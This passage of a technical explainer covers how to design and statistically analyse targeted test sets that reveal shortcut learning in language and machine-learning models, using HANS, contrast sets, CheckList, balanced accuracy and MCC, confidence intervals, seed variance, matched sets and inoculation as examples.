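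A higher HANS score doesn't always mean better inference. When Min and colleagues added a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score on HANS rose to 87%, but its score on MNLI fell to 75%. The graphs exaggerated small differences between the sentences, so the model answered "no" more often on both sets. This helped on HANS, where models usually err by answering "yes" too often. Testers can detect such a shift by scoring the two labels separately.

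### Contrast sets

HANS depended on correctly guessing three shortcuts that models might use. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a design that does not require the tester to name a shortcut. Experts take a case from the general test set and make a small edit that changes the right answer. The edit keeps most of the original wording, including any accidental cues. A model that relies on those cues will tend to give the same answer before and after the edit.

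For example, one of their sets tests whether a parser attaches a phrase to the right word. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" describes "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", the phrase "with great urgency" describes "demanded".

The main measure is consistency, the share of groups in which the model is right about the original and every edited version. It is stricter than accuracy. Suppose we pair each loan applicant with a copy who differs only in having missed a payment, and this changes the right answer. The income-only model gives the same answer for both, so it is right about one member of every pair. Its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is 0%.

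The parser chose the right attachment in 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones, and got both versions right in 17.3% of pairs (its consistency). If its errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right in about 30% of pairs (0.647 × 0.460). The lower figure suggests that it often made the same choice in both versions, which could be right in only one of them. Gardner and colleagues similarly infer that the parser had a fixed preference for attaching "with" to either "demanded" or "talks", whatever followed. By contrast, a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative had a consistency of 77.8%, almost exactly what unrelated errors would produce.

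Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and the models they tested scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the edited cases. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a set of 1,000 took 17 to 50 hours of expert work. The experts did not check their edits against a model's answers, because choosing edits that one model gets wrong would fit the set to that model's peculiarities. Gardner and colleagues also recommend that a dataset's creators write its contrast sets, since they know best which abilities it should test.

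### CheckList

Experts still need a way to decide what to test. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Beyond Accuracy* with CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are abilities the task may require, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test. The table shows one example of each type, with the late-2019 failure rate of a commercial Google service that classified text as positive, negative or neutral.

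| Type of test | What should happen | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The model gives the right answer to a simple case | "I didn't love the food" is negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | A change that should not matter leaves the answer the same | A tweet mentions Canada instead of Cuba | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | A change does not move the answer the wrong way | Adding "You are lame" does not make a tweet more positive | 34.6% |

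A minimum functionality test resembles a condition-isolating set, since every case is simple apart from the feature under test. An invariance test instead checks whether a feature outside the rule affects the answer. The tester changes that feature and compares the model's answers before and after, so the test needs no labels.

The negation tests also show why it isn't enough to pick out the general test cases that contain a feature, a subset called a slice. In one general set, 18% of the sentences contained a negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of these correctly, close to its overall score of 92.7%. Yet it failed 84.8% of the simple sentences that end with a negation, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". A sentence can contain "not" without its label depending on it. For example, the word "wonderful" is enough to classify a review that calls a film "not long, and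 wonderful from start to finish".

To see whether the method helps people find faults, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to test a model. Those who worked without help wrote an average of 5.8 tests and found 2.2 faults they considered worth fixing. Those given the list of abilities averaged 10.2 tests and 5.5 faults, and those also given the software averaged 13.5 and 6.2, so most of the benefit came from the list. Each group had only six people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that thinking of what to test is a large part of the work.

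### Checking the test set itself

A low score on a specific set might come from a fault in the set, so the labels are the first thing to check. When a program derives them from a written rule, another person should work out some of the answers by hand. For language, independent experts should label a sample without seeing the intended answers. McCoy and colleagues asked three linguists who did not know the project, and the linguists agreed with the HANS labels 97% of the time. Disagreement often reveals ambiguous cases, such as arithmetic problems in which a supposedly irrelevant detail could reasonably change the answer.

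Scores from ordinary people show whether the specific set is harder than the general one. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, after McCoy and colleagues excluded those who failed simple control questions. In an earlier study, crowd workers scored 92% on MNLI. HANS is therefore harder for people too, which could explain part of the gap between a model's scores on the two sets. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both labels, with 75% on entailment and 77% on non-entailment, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the models' failures were almost all on one label. GPT-4o's score of 82% is between those of the crowd workers and the linguists.

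Gardner and colleagues made a similar comparison for four of their contrast sets, testing people who had not written the edits. On film reviews, the human score fell by 0.4 points and the model's by 9.6. On questions about what a pronoun or description refers to, the human score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so part of the model's drop may be because the edited questions were harder.

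The set also needs enough cases of each label. If it contained only applications that should be refused, a model that refused everyone would get a perfect score. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about seven points when measured on 50 cases of a label, and about 1.6 points when measured on 1,000. These figures assume that the cases are independent, but cases from the same template are not. BERT's 16% on the lexical overlap failures is the average of its scores on five templates, which were 0%, 0%, 18%, 25% and 39%. Different templates could have changed the average considerably, however many sentences McCoy and colleagues generated from each.

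Finally, the specific set may contain a shortcut of its own. Testers can look for one by scoring a very simple rule, or a model that receives only part of each case. In language inference, a common check is to train a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should do no better than chance, but McCoy and colleagues note that such classifiers had done far better on standard datasets. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) applies this check to a new Hebrew dataset. The sample has 236 cases of each of the three labels, so chance is one third.

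In a related check, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) measures how well models do on MNLI after removing all nouns. GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance performance, and the newer Grok 4.7 kept 43%. Success without nouns is weaker evidence of a shortcut than success without the premise, because the remaining words can still legitimately indicate the answer.

For a condition-isolating set, the tester can score every rule that uses a single feature. Suppose a heritage set has 600 homes, and half should be refused because they date from before 1900 and lack approval. If the other 300 all had approval, a model that refused every home without approval would score 100%, although the council requires approval only for old homes. The tester can prevent this by using 150 newer homes without approval and 150 old homes with approval as the other 300. A rule that uses only approval is then wrong about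 the newer homes, and a rule that uses only the year is wrong about the old homes with approval. Both rules score 75%, so a model has to score above 75%, not just above the base rate of 50%, to show that it combines the two features.

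## Measuring the gap

The size of the gap depends on both what the model has learned and the mix of labels in the specific test set. If most cases in that set have the same right answer, a model can ignore the condition under test and lose only a few points. This happened in an experiment on Dutch tort law, which determines who has to pay for harm.

### A small gap in Dutch tort law

Under the Dutch civil code, a person must repair damage if five conditions hold. There must be damage, the person's act must have caused it, and the act must be unlawful and imputable to the person. If the act broke a statutory duty, that duty must also be meant to prevent this kind of damage. An act is imputable if it results from the person's fault, or from a cause for which the person is answerable by law or by common opinion.

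Steging and colleagues expressed this rule with ten yes-or-no features, which allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. Only 112 of these create a duty to repair. Networks trained on 5,000 examples that covered every case learned the rule almost perfectly. The researchers then trained networks on only 500 examples, half of them positive, which covered 35.35% of the cases. Over 50 repetitions, these networks averaged 98 to 99% on the general test set.

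The specific set for imputability consists of the 112 positive cases and 16 that fail only this condition. (The paper's formulas swap the names "unlawfulness" and "imputability", but the set sizes match the statute's text, which Steging and colleagues reproduce in their later description of the data.) The networks scored 91 to 94% on this set, a gap of four to eight points. This gap is small, but a network that treated every act as imputable would still score 87.5%.

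The paper also gives the mean output of the networks with three hidden layers. It was 1 for imputable acts, as it should be, and 0.875 for the others, where it should be 0. Steging and colleagues conclude that the networks wrongly imputed 87.5% of these acts and largely ignored the condition. However, 87.5% of 16 is 14 errors, which would make the accuracy

(112 + 2) / 128 = 89.1%.

This is below the range they report. Treating the outputs as probabilities doesn't remove the conflict. For 16 outputs to average 0.875, at least 12 must be above 0.5, so accuracy could be at most 90.6%.

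The figures for unlawfulness conflict in the opposite direction. A mean output of 0.018 on the 56 lawful acts suggests an accuracy of about 99%, but the reported range is 92 to 95%. A possible explanation is that the outputs come from a single network instead of an average over 50, since 0.875 is exactly 14/16 and 0.018 is 1/56 to three decimals. In that case the accuracies are the better guide. They imply that the average network had learned something about imputability but was still wrong about roughly 8 to 12 of the 16 acts that were not imputable, the cases that imputability decided.

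The training data explain this result. The figure of 35.35% corresponds to 362 cases, the size of a training set with all 112 positive cases and 250 different negative ones. Such a set includes, on average, about four of the 16 cases in which imputability alone decides the outcome. A network that ignored imputability would still score 99.1% on the general test set.

### Scores that take the labels into account

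The simplest remedy is to compare the specific score with the base rate b, the score of a model that always gives the more common answer. The share of the possible improvement that the model achieves is

(accuracy − b) / (1 − b).

For the network with 14 errors, this is (0.891 − 0.875) / 0.125 = 0.125, or an eighth of the way from ignoring the condition to applying it perfectly.

Testers can also score the two labels separately. Let TP and TN be the numbers of positive and negative cases that the model gets right, FN the number of positive cases it calls negative, and FP the number of negative cases it calls positive. Then

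- accuracy on positive cases = TP / (TP + FN)
- accuracy on negative cases = TN / (TN + FP)
- balanced accuracy = the average of these two
- Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The MCC runs from −1 to 1, and a model that guesses at random scores about 0. The formula is undefined for a model that always gives the same answer, but by convention its MCC is also 0. The table applies these measures to four possible networks that classify every positive case in the imputability set correctly.

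| Errors on the 16 negative cases | Accuracy | Accuracy on negative cases | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (ignores imputability) | 87.5% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 14 | 89.1% | 12.5% | 56.3% | 0.33 |
| 8 | 93.8% | 50% | 75% | 0.68 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

*Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2023) recommends the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for all tasks with two labels. In its example, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in 81.55% of the cases collected. A model that always predicts a violation has an accuracy of 81.55% and an F1 score of 89.83%, higher than the best published result the paper cites, but its MCC is 0.

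They also report that the MCC mostly ranked their own models differently than accuracy did. The difference seems to come from a misprint, because the MCC columns in their table are shifted one place relative to the accuracy columns. With the columns realigned, the two rankings nearly always agree. Their test sets had equal numbers of each label, and on such sets the MCC is usually close to 2 × accuracy − 1, so it adds little information beyond accuracy.

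The MCC is hard to compare across conditions because it still depends on the mix of labels. If half of the imputability set were negative, a network that was right about every positive case and 12.5% of the negative ones would have an MCC of 0.26 instead of 0.33, but its balanced accuracy would stay at 56.3%. Balanced accuracy is therefore the better choice when the specific sets have different base rates, and the general score should use the same measure.

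A single score does not show where the errors are. A welfare network that accepts both sexes fifteen years too early scores 85% on the age set, and so would a network that made the same number of errors at random ages. A plot of the output against age, with one curve for each sex, distinguishes the two. Steging and colleagues drew such plots for their replication, which showed that networks trained on 50,000 type B cases switched from refusal to acceptance at the correct ages. Their curves are averages over 50 runs. A gradual slope in an average may come from 50 networks that each have a sharp threshold at a different age, so it is safer to plot some individual runs as well.

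### How precise the gap is

Both scores are estimates unless the test sets contain every possible case. For a score p on n independent cases, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

If the two sets are separate, the standard error of the gap is

SE(gap) = √(SE(general)² + SE(specific)²),

and an approximate 95% interval is the gap ± 1.96 × SE(gap). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same formulas for comparing two language models.

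Suppose a model scores 98% on 5,000 general cases and 80% on 200 specific ones. The standard errors are 0.2 and 2.8 points, so the gap is 18 points, plus or minus about 5.6. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the specific set, so adding 600 specific cases would halve the interval, while adding 5,000 general cases would barely change it.

These intervals rely on a normal approximation that fails on small sets. If a model gets all 20 cases right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though its score on further cases were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small test sets for models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 cases, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval,

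(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 20 right answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For 160 out of 200, it runs from 73.9% to 85.0%, almost the same as the ordinary interval of 74.5% to 85.5%. The choice of interval matters most for small test sets and for scores near 0% or 100%.

### Cases that are not independent

The formulas above overstate the precision of scores on a test set built from a few templates, such as HANS. For BERT's 16% accuracy on the cases where lexical overlap fails, they give a standard error of 0.5 points. If we treat the five templates as a sample of those that McCoy and colleagues could have written, the standard error is about 7.5 points.

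Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for groups of related questions. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, they were three times as large as the ordinary ones. But Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals are also too narrow when there is little data. An alternative is to resample whole groups at random and see how much the score varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with the paraphrases of each question. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

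Contrast sets need a different calculation because each edited case has a matching original. Let b be the share of pairs in which the model is right only about the original, and c the share in which it is right only about the edited version. For n pairs,

gap = b − c, and SE(gap) = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n).

Miller calls pairing a "free" gain in precision when two models answer the same questions, because both tend to get the same questions wrong. On a contrast set, a shortcut can make pairing reduce precision instead. The parser that Gardner and colleagues tested got only the original sentence right in 47.4% of pairs and only the edited one right in 28.7%. The gap is 18.7 points, but its standard error is 23% larger than the formula for separate sets would give, because the parser usually got one version wrong when it got the other right.

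Pairing does help when testers compare two models on one specific set, for example before and after retraining. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems. With separate error bars, two typical models have to differ by 11 points before the difference is significant. A paired comparison lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired and clustered comparisons to more than two models.

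Miller advises against reducing this variation by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. A lower temperature changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the variation between questions. Asking each question several times and averaging the results is better.

### Several conditions, and sets that contain every case

A tester who examines many conditions will find some gaps by chance. With six conditions and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the risk of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%, if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of conditions. The multiplier in the interval then rises from 1.96 to about 2.64, and the margin in the example above grows from 5.6 points to 7.5. An 18-point gap is still well above this margin, but a 6-point gap now falls within it.

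The 128 imputability cases need no interval of this kind because they are all the cases that the rule allows when the other four conditions are satisfied. If a network makes 14 errors on them, 89.1% is its exact score, not an estimate for a larger population. Wang notes that uncertainty from the choice of questions disappears if the tester cares only about a fixed set, such as the published questions of a driving test. If a model's answers vary, the uncertainty from that variation remains.

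The imputability set gives every combination of features the same weight, but some combinations may rarely occur in real disputes. Even an exact score on every possible case therefore doesn't estimate how often the model will be wrong in court.

### Why one training run is not enough

Training a network usually involves random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of the examples. These tend to have little effect on the general score but can have a large effect on a specific score.

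In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. All the runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. The general scores, measured on 9,815 MNLI examples not used in training, were all between 83.6% and 84.8%. The table shows the scores on the HANS cases where the heuristics fail.

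| HANS cases | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap fails (all five templates) | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| – passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |
| Subsequence fails | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 points |
| Constituent fails | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 points |

The gap for lexical overlap could have been about 30 points or about 80, depending on the run. The 16% in the original HANS experiment is one standard deviation below the mean of these 100 runs. If another model had scored slightly higher, also in a single run, that would have been weak evidence that it handled word order better.

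The same pattern appears well beyond language inference. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but follow different rules. To look for this, they trained each model several times with different random seeds, confirmed that the general scores were nearly equal, and then ran specific tests.

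Researchers trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, fifty times. The mean accuracy on ordinary photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same photographs, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which of the fifty classifiers would do better on the altered ones. A larger classifier, first trained on 300 million images, showed the same pattern on some kinds of distortion.

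Another of their experiments comes closer to testing one condition. The task was to decide which person a pronoun refers to, and the grammar of every test sentence determined the answer. They pretrained BERT five times and trained each version on the task twenty times. The 100 models had general accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then measured the correlation between each model's preference for "she" or "he" and the actual share of women in each profession. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some models relied on the stereotype much more than others.

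Differences between runs can also be noise from a small test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times and found that the general scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Most of this variation came from the particular images in the test set. Jordan estimated that the underlying standard deviation, measured on an unlimited supply of similar images, would be only 0.03 points. Developers who keep the run with the best general score therefore gain almost no accuracy on new images of the same kind. In a separate experiment with 1,000 runs on a larger collection of photographs, the underlying standard deviation was again 0.03 points on ordinary images but 0.26 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects, so the runs did differ in how well they classified sketches.

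D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test to make this distinction for small slices. They had trained a skin-condition classifier ten times, and its accuracy varied more between runs for some skin types than for the whole test set. They repeatedly shuffled the skin-type labels among the images to create random groups of the same sizes, then measured how much accuracy varied between runs on those groups. For one skin type with 437 images, accuracy often varied as much on the random groups as on the real one (p = 0.29). For another with 798 images, it rarely did (p = 0.03), which suggests a real difference between the runs, although the researchers call this result exploratory.

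The spread between runs can help show where a wrong rule came from. Nearly every BERT run failed on passives, so something all the runs shared must have led to the wrong rule, whether the MNLI data, the pretrained model or the training method. On subject–object swaps, the runs ranged from total failure to better than chance, so the rule each run learned depended on random choices in training. In the welfare experiment, networks trained on 2,400 type A cases failed the distance test as uniformly as BERT failed on passives, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points.

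The number of runs a tester needs depends on whether they are judging a training method or one finished model. For a training method, the tester should average over several runs and report the spread. With a standard deviation of 12 points, as for lexical overlap, the mean of five runs has a standard error of about 5 points. For a finished model that an agency plans to use, the tester needs to test only that model, since it will keep the rule it learned. But the result does not apply to a retrained version, even if the data, code and general score are the same.

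## What else can cause a gap, and what its absence shows

A model that follows the intended rule fairly well can still show a gap. The specific cases may be harder for anyone, their wording or mix of features may be unusual, some of their labels may be wrong, or someone may have chosen them because models had gotten them wrong. A tester has to rule out these explanations before blaming the gap on a shortcut or a missing condition.

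### Harder cases, odd wording and wrong labels

Human scores can show whether the specific cases are harder for people too, as with HANS and the contrast sets, but many test sets lack them. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) notes that most tasks on Dynabench, a platform where people write cases to fool a model, had no human scores.

Human scores help less with odd wording, because people can ignore a strange phrase that confuses a model. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, studied "stress tests" for language inference, most of which another group had made by altering ordinary examples. The negation test adds "and false is not true" to the end of the hypothesis. The right answer stays the same, but a model may change its answer because it associates "not" with contradiction, or because it was not trained on sentences with such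 an ending. Another stress test adds "and true is true", which is just as odd but contains no "not". If a model lost as many points on that test, negation would probably not be the cause.

Faulty labels can also cause a gap, especially in borderline cases. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) cites an earlier finding that a fifth of the examples in several inference datasets are significantly ambiguous. Even experts disagree about labels. For *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), physicians marked the errors in step-by-step medical reasoning. When two physicians independently marked the same 5,763 steps, they agreed on 84.7%. The researchers also dropped 1,600 cases in which a vote among three language models did not support the physicians' corrections. This filter may remove mistakes, but it may also remove cases that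 the physicians got right and the models got wrong, which would hide a gap.

### A matched set in which the shortcut works

A matched set controls for both difficulty and odd wording. Its cases are similar to those in the specific set in wording, length, subject and labels, but the suspected shortcut gives the right answer on them.

Suppose a bank uses a model to pick out complaints from its post, and a tester suspects that the model treats every letter with the word "refund" as a complaint. The tester writes two sets of 400 letters, each half complaints. In the shortcut-breaking set, only the letters that are not complaints mention a refund. In the matched set, only the complaints do. The tester also asks people to sort the letters, with these invented results:

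| Test set | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| General | 96% | 98% |
| Matched (the shortcut gives the right answer) | 88% | 94% |
| Shortcut-breaking (the shortcut gives the wrong answer) | 64% | 93% |

The gap is 32 points, but the model also loses 8 points on the matched set. The shortcut can only help there, so something else must cause that loss. Subtracting it from the gap leaves 24 points, which is the difference between the model's scores on the matched set (88) and the shortcut-breaking set (64). People score one point lower on the shortcut-breaking set than on the matched set, which leaves about 23 points to attribute to the shortcut. With 400 letters in each set, the margin of error is about 7 points.

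If the model had scored 66% on the matched set, the difference would have been only 2 points. The tester would then need another explanation for most of the gap.

A simple model shows what the difference measures. Suppose the bank's model follows the shortcut on a share u of the letters and judges the rest by their content, with accuracy a. Then

matched score = u + (1 − u)a, and shortcut-breaking score = (1 − u)a.

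The difference is u, so on these assumptions the model follows the shortcut on 24% of the letters. Its accuracy on the rest is 0.64 / 0.76 = 84%. This is below the matched score of 88% because the shortcut raises that score, so the 8-point drop understates how hard the new letters are for the model.

Both sets need the same mix of labels. In HANS, the heuristics give the right answer on every entailment example and the wrong answer on all the others, so a general tendency to answer "entailment" would produce the same gap.

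Matching is also useful when researchers remove examples from training data to see what those examples contribute. Zheng and colleagues trained one error-detecting model without the examples that contained a missed safety check. They trained a second model with those examples but without an equal number of others, matched on source, severity, length and number of errors. The second model's detection rate for missed safety checks was 20 percentage points higher. Both models had the same number of training examples, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

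### Cases chosen because models failed them

Choosing cases by their results can create a gap out of chance errors. Suppose seven models each get 2% of cases wrong, at random and independently. The chance that at least one of them gets a given case wrong is 1 − 0.98⁷ = 13.2%. If a tester collects all such cases, each model's accuracy on them will be about

1 − 0.02 / 0.132 = 84.8%.

Every model now shows a gap of 13 points, although the cases have nothing in common but bad luck.

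Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, a study of language models as judges. A judge reads a question and two answers, one with a planted error, and picks the better answer. Most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most measures, which left little room to compare them, so the researchers made a harder subset from the 245 pairs, out of 2,092, that at least one judge had got wrong.

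This selection also changed the mix of cases. The full set had equal numbers of four types of error, but fabricated facts made up 62% of the subset and reversed logic only 6.5%.

As a control, Li and colleagues built 139 hard pairs without looking at the judges' errors. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the judges, add a minor flaw to the better answer and some true statements to the worse one. The table shows how often two of the judges picked the right answer when the worse one left out an essential qualification.

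| Judge | Pairs chosen by judges' errors | Pairs built independently |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2% | 36.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.5% | 33.3% |

Sonnet, the most accurate judge overall, trailed the smaller Haiku by 11.3 points on the selected pairs but not on the independent ones. Selection may have caused this difference, but it could also be due to chance, because the two sets contained only 39 and 30 pairs of this type and the judges' 95% intervals overlapped on both.

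Li and colleagues still argue for the broader finding that overall accuracy does not predict how well a judge notices omissions. On the independent pairs, the two judges with the best omission scores, 56.7% and 51.7%, were among the three weakest overall. But guessing would score 50%, so these two may have come out ahead only because the flawed answers misled the stronger judges more often.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

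A real gap may arise because the training data contained too few of the relevant cases, or because the model is unable to learn the condition. Liu, Schwartz and Smith proposed a way to tell these causes apart, which they call inoculation because it exposes the model to a small dose of the cases it fails.

The tester divides the specific set into a small training part and a test part. After measuring the gap, the tester trains the model further (fine-tuning) on a few cases from the training part until its score on held-out ordinary cases stops improving. The tester then scores the model again on both test sets. Liu and colleagues describe three outcomes.

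| Specific score | General score | Likely explanation | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the general score | Stays high | The original training data lacked such cases | Word overlap, negation |
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | The model cannot adapt to these cases | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| May rise or not | Falls | The two sets conflict, for example in their labels or accidental patterns | Numerical reasoning, Adversarial SQuAD |

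"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" tested ESIM and Decomposable Attention, two of the models that also failed on HANS. Fine-tuning ESIM on only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of its original training data, closed more than 90% of the gap on the negation test and on the word overlap test, which adds "and true is true".

With misspelled words, by contrast, further training closed little of the gap, even for a version of ESIM that also processed individual letters. It also closed little of the gap on the length mismatch test, which makes the premise much longer, but ESIM's gap there was only 2.5 points to begin with.

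On numerical reasoning, ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and Decomposable Attention with 750, but both did substantially worse on the general set afterwards. Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn arithmetic from so few examples, and found that three simple rules solved more than 80% of the test. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labeled "neutral". The models could therefore have closed the gap by learning a new shortcut.

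Something similar probably happened on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test that adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. After training on 400 examples, one model closed more than 60% of the gap, but its score on the ordinary test dropped by 7%. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence.

The same doubt applies to the word overlap and negation results, although the general scores held up. Every added example ended with the same phrase, so the models may have learned to ignore that phrase while remaining just as sensitive to word overlap or negation elsewhere. Checking this would require tests with different wording. A quick recovery also does not make the original model's errors acceptable. Even if its training data lacked the relevant cases, it still got them wrong and would do so in use.

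Inoculation can have no effect because of the test set rather than the model. If the labels were random, for example, further training would not help because there would be nothing to learn. Inoculation is also uninformative if nearly all the cases have the same label. One stress test, on words with opposite meanings, contains only contradictions, so a model could close the gap by always answering "contradiction".

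### A shortcut in the data may go unused

Finding a shortcut in a dataset does not show that a model uses it. In *XU-RS*, a study of how models express uncertainty, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on questions about fictional diseases. Each question described a patient and several diagnostic tests, and the classifier chose the right diagnosis about 91.7% of the time. The researchers later discovered that the first test named in each case description always pointed to the diagnosis labelled as correct. A model could have scored 100% without working out which result belonged to which test.

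Achara and colleagues did not establish whether their classifier used this shortcut. Since it scored less than 100%, it can't have followed the order of the tests every time, but it may often have done so. A specific test set could show whether it did by reversing the order of the tests in each description without changing their results. The researchers instead built a new dataset in which the order was unrelated to the answer. The classifiers they trained on it did not meet their standards on questions with unfamiliar wording. That result doesn't show what the first classifier had learned, because the new dataset differed in other ways too.

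Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, ran a test of this kind on SNLI, an inference dataset with a well-known shortcut. A model that read only the hypothesis was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for the same type of model given both the premise and the hypothesis. Many researchers had taken such results as a sign that models trained on this data ignore the premise.

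Srikanth and Rudinger picked examples that a simple model could solve from the hypothesis alone or from word patterns. They then rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed, as in a contrast set. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise that puts the girl in a green field. In the edited premise, she rides through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is now true.

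Srikanth and Rudinger edited 300 SNLI examples and 300 from a related task. The full model scored at least 75% for seven of the eight kinds of label change, so it clearly used the premise, but it scored only 42% when the label changed from "neutral" to "entailment". It averaged 73% on the edited SNLI examples, 18 points below its ordinary score. The shortcut may explain part of this gap, but so may disputed labels, since the two annotators did not always agree. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high score from the hypothesis alone is a warning that a model might ignore the premise, but does not prove that it does.

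### What the absence of a gap shows

If a model does equally well on the general and specific sets, that is evidence that it does not rely on the shortcut the specific set was designed to break, though it may rely on others. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, planted one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, so that only the two together revealed the label. Checking one sentence at a time did not reveal the pattern, but a model given both sentences could easily exploit it.

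Feng and colleagues found a milder version in SNLI itself. Other researchers had treated the examples that a model could not solve from the hypothesis alone as free of shortcuts. When Feng and colleagues also gave the model one word of the premise, it solved 15% of these examples. The added word looked useless to a person, so they concluded that the model was using another accidental pattern.

A gap can also stay hidden because the specific cases are easier than the general ones. Suppose the bank's model scores 90% on the general set, 90% on the shortcut-breaking set and 99% on the matched set. There is no gap, but the model scores 9 points lower on the shortcut-breaking set than on the matched set, which suggests that it uses the shortcut. A matched set is therefore worth including when the specific cases are short and simple, even if there is no gap.

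Finally, the model may have trained on the specific set. This is a particular risk for large language models, which learn from much of the public internet. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that testers should choose cases unlike anything such a model has encountered, rather than cases from the same distribution as its training data.

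If 100 examples can close most of a gap, as in the inoculation results, a few leaked cases could make a specific set useless. Cases scattered through a huge training collection would probably have less effect than concentrated fine-tuning, however. HANS has been public since 2019, so exposure to it may have contributed to later models' higher scores.

Searching for copies is only a partial safeguard. Zheng and colleagues compared the text of their training and test questions and removed nine overlaps. Such a comparison can miss paraphrases, and theirs did not cover the text used to train the underlying language models. Writing new cases and keeping them private is safer. This takes little work for a condition-isolating set, because a program can produce new cases from the same written rule. A much lower score on the new cases than on the published ones would suggest a leak.

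### The dispute over adversarial test sets

An adversarial test set consists of cases that people or an algorithm chose because a particular model, the adversary, gets them wrong. Bowman and Dahl object to using such sets as general benchmarks. A new model can outscore the adversary by making fewer errors or just by making different ones, which the set doesn't test for. Selection can also remove whole areas of the task that the adversary handles well. Any imperfect model would score zero on a set made of its own errors, even if it made very few.

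Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, goes further and calls absolute scores on adversarial test sets "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". Even a careful person sometimes disagrees with the majority label, so one could build a set from only those cases, and that person would score 0% on it. Bowman found papers that cited low adversarial scores as proof that language models ignore negation, without mentioning how the cases had been chosen. He argues that such claims make researchers less credible when they warn about real harms.

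Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), who introduced Dynabench, answer several of these objections. In Dynabench, people check that each supposed model error really is one. Using several models as adversaries makes the test set less dependent on the quirks of any one model. They also recommend testing new models on all earlier rounds of cases and on good fixed test sets, and ideally combining adversarial cases with ordinary ones. They concede that they cannot guarantee that the cases will suit future models.

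Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, put the dispute to a test. They used 18 language models in turn as the adversary and removed the test examples that simple classifiers could solve from that model's internal representations. Both sides found some support:

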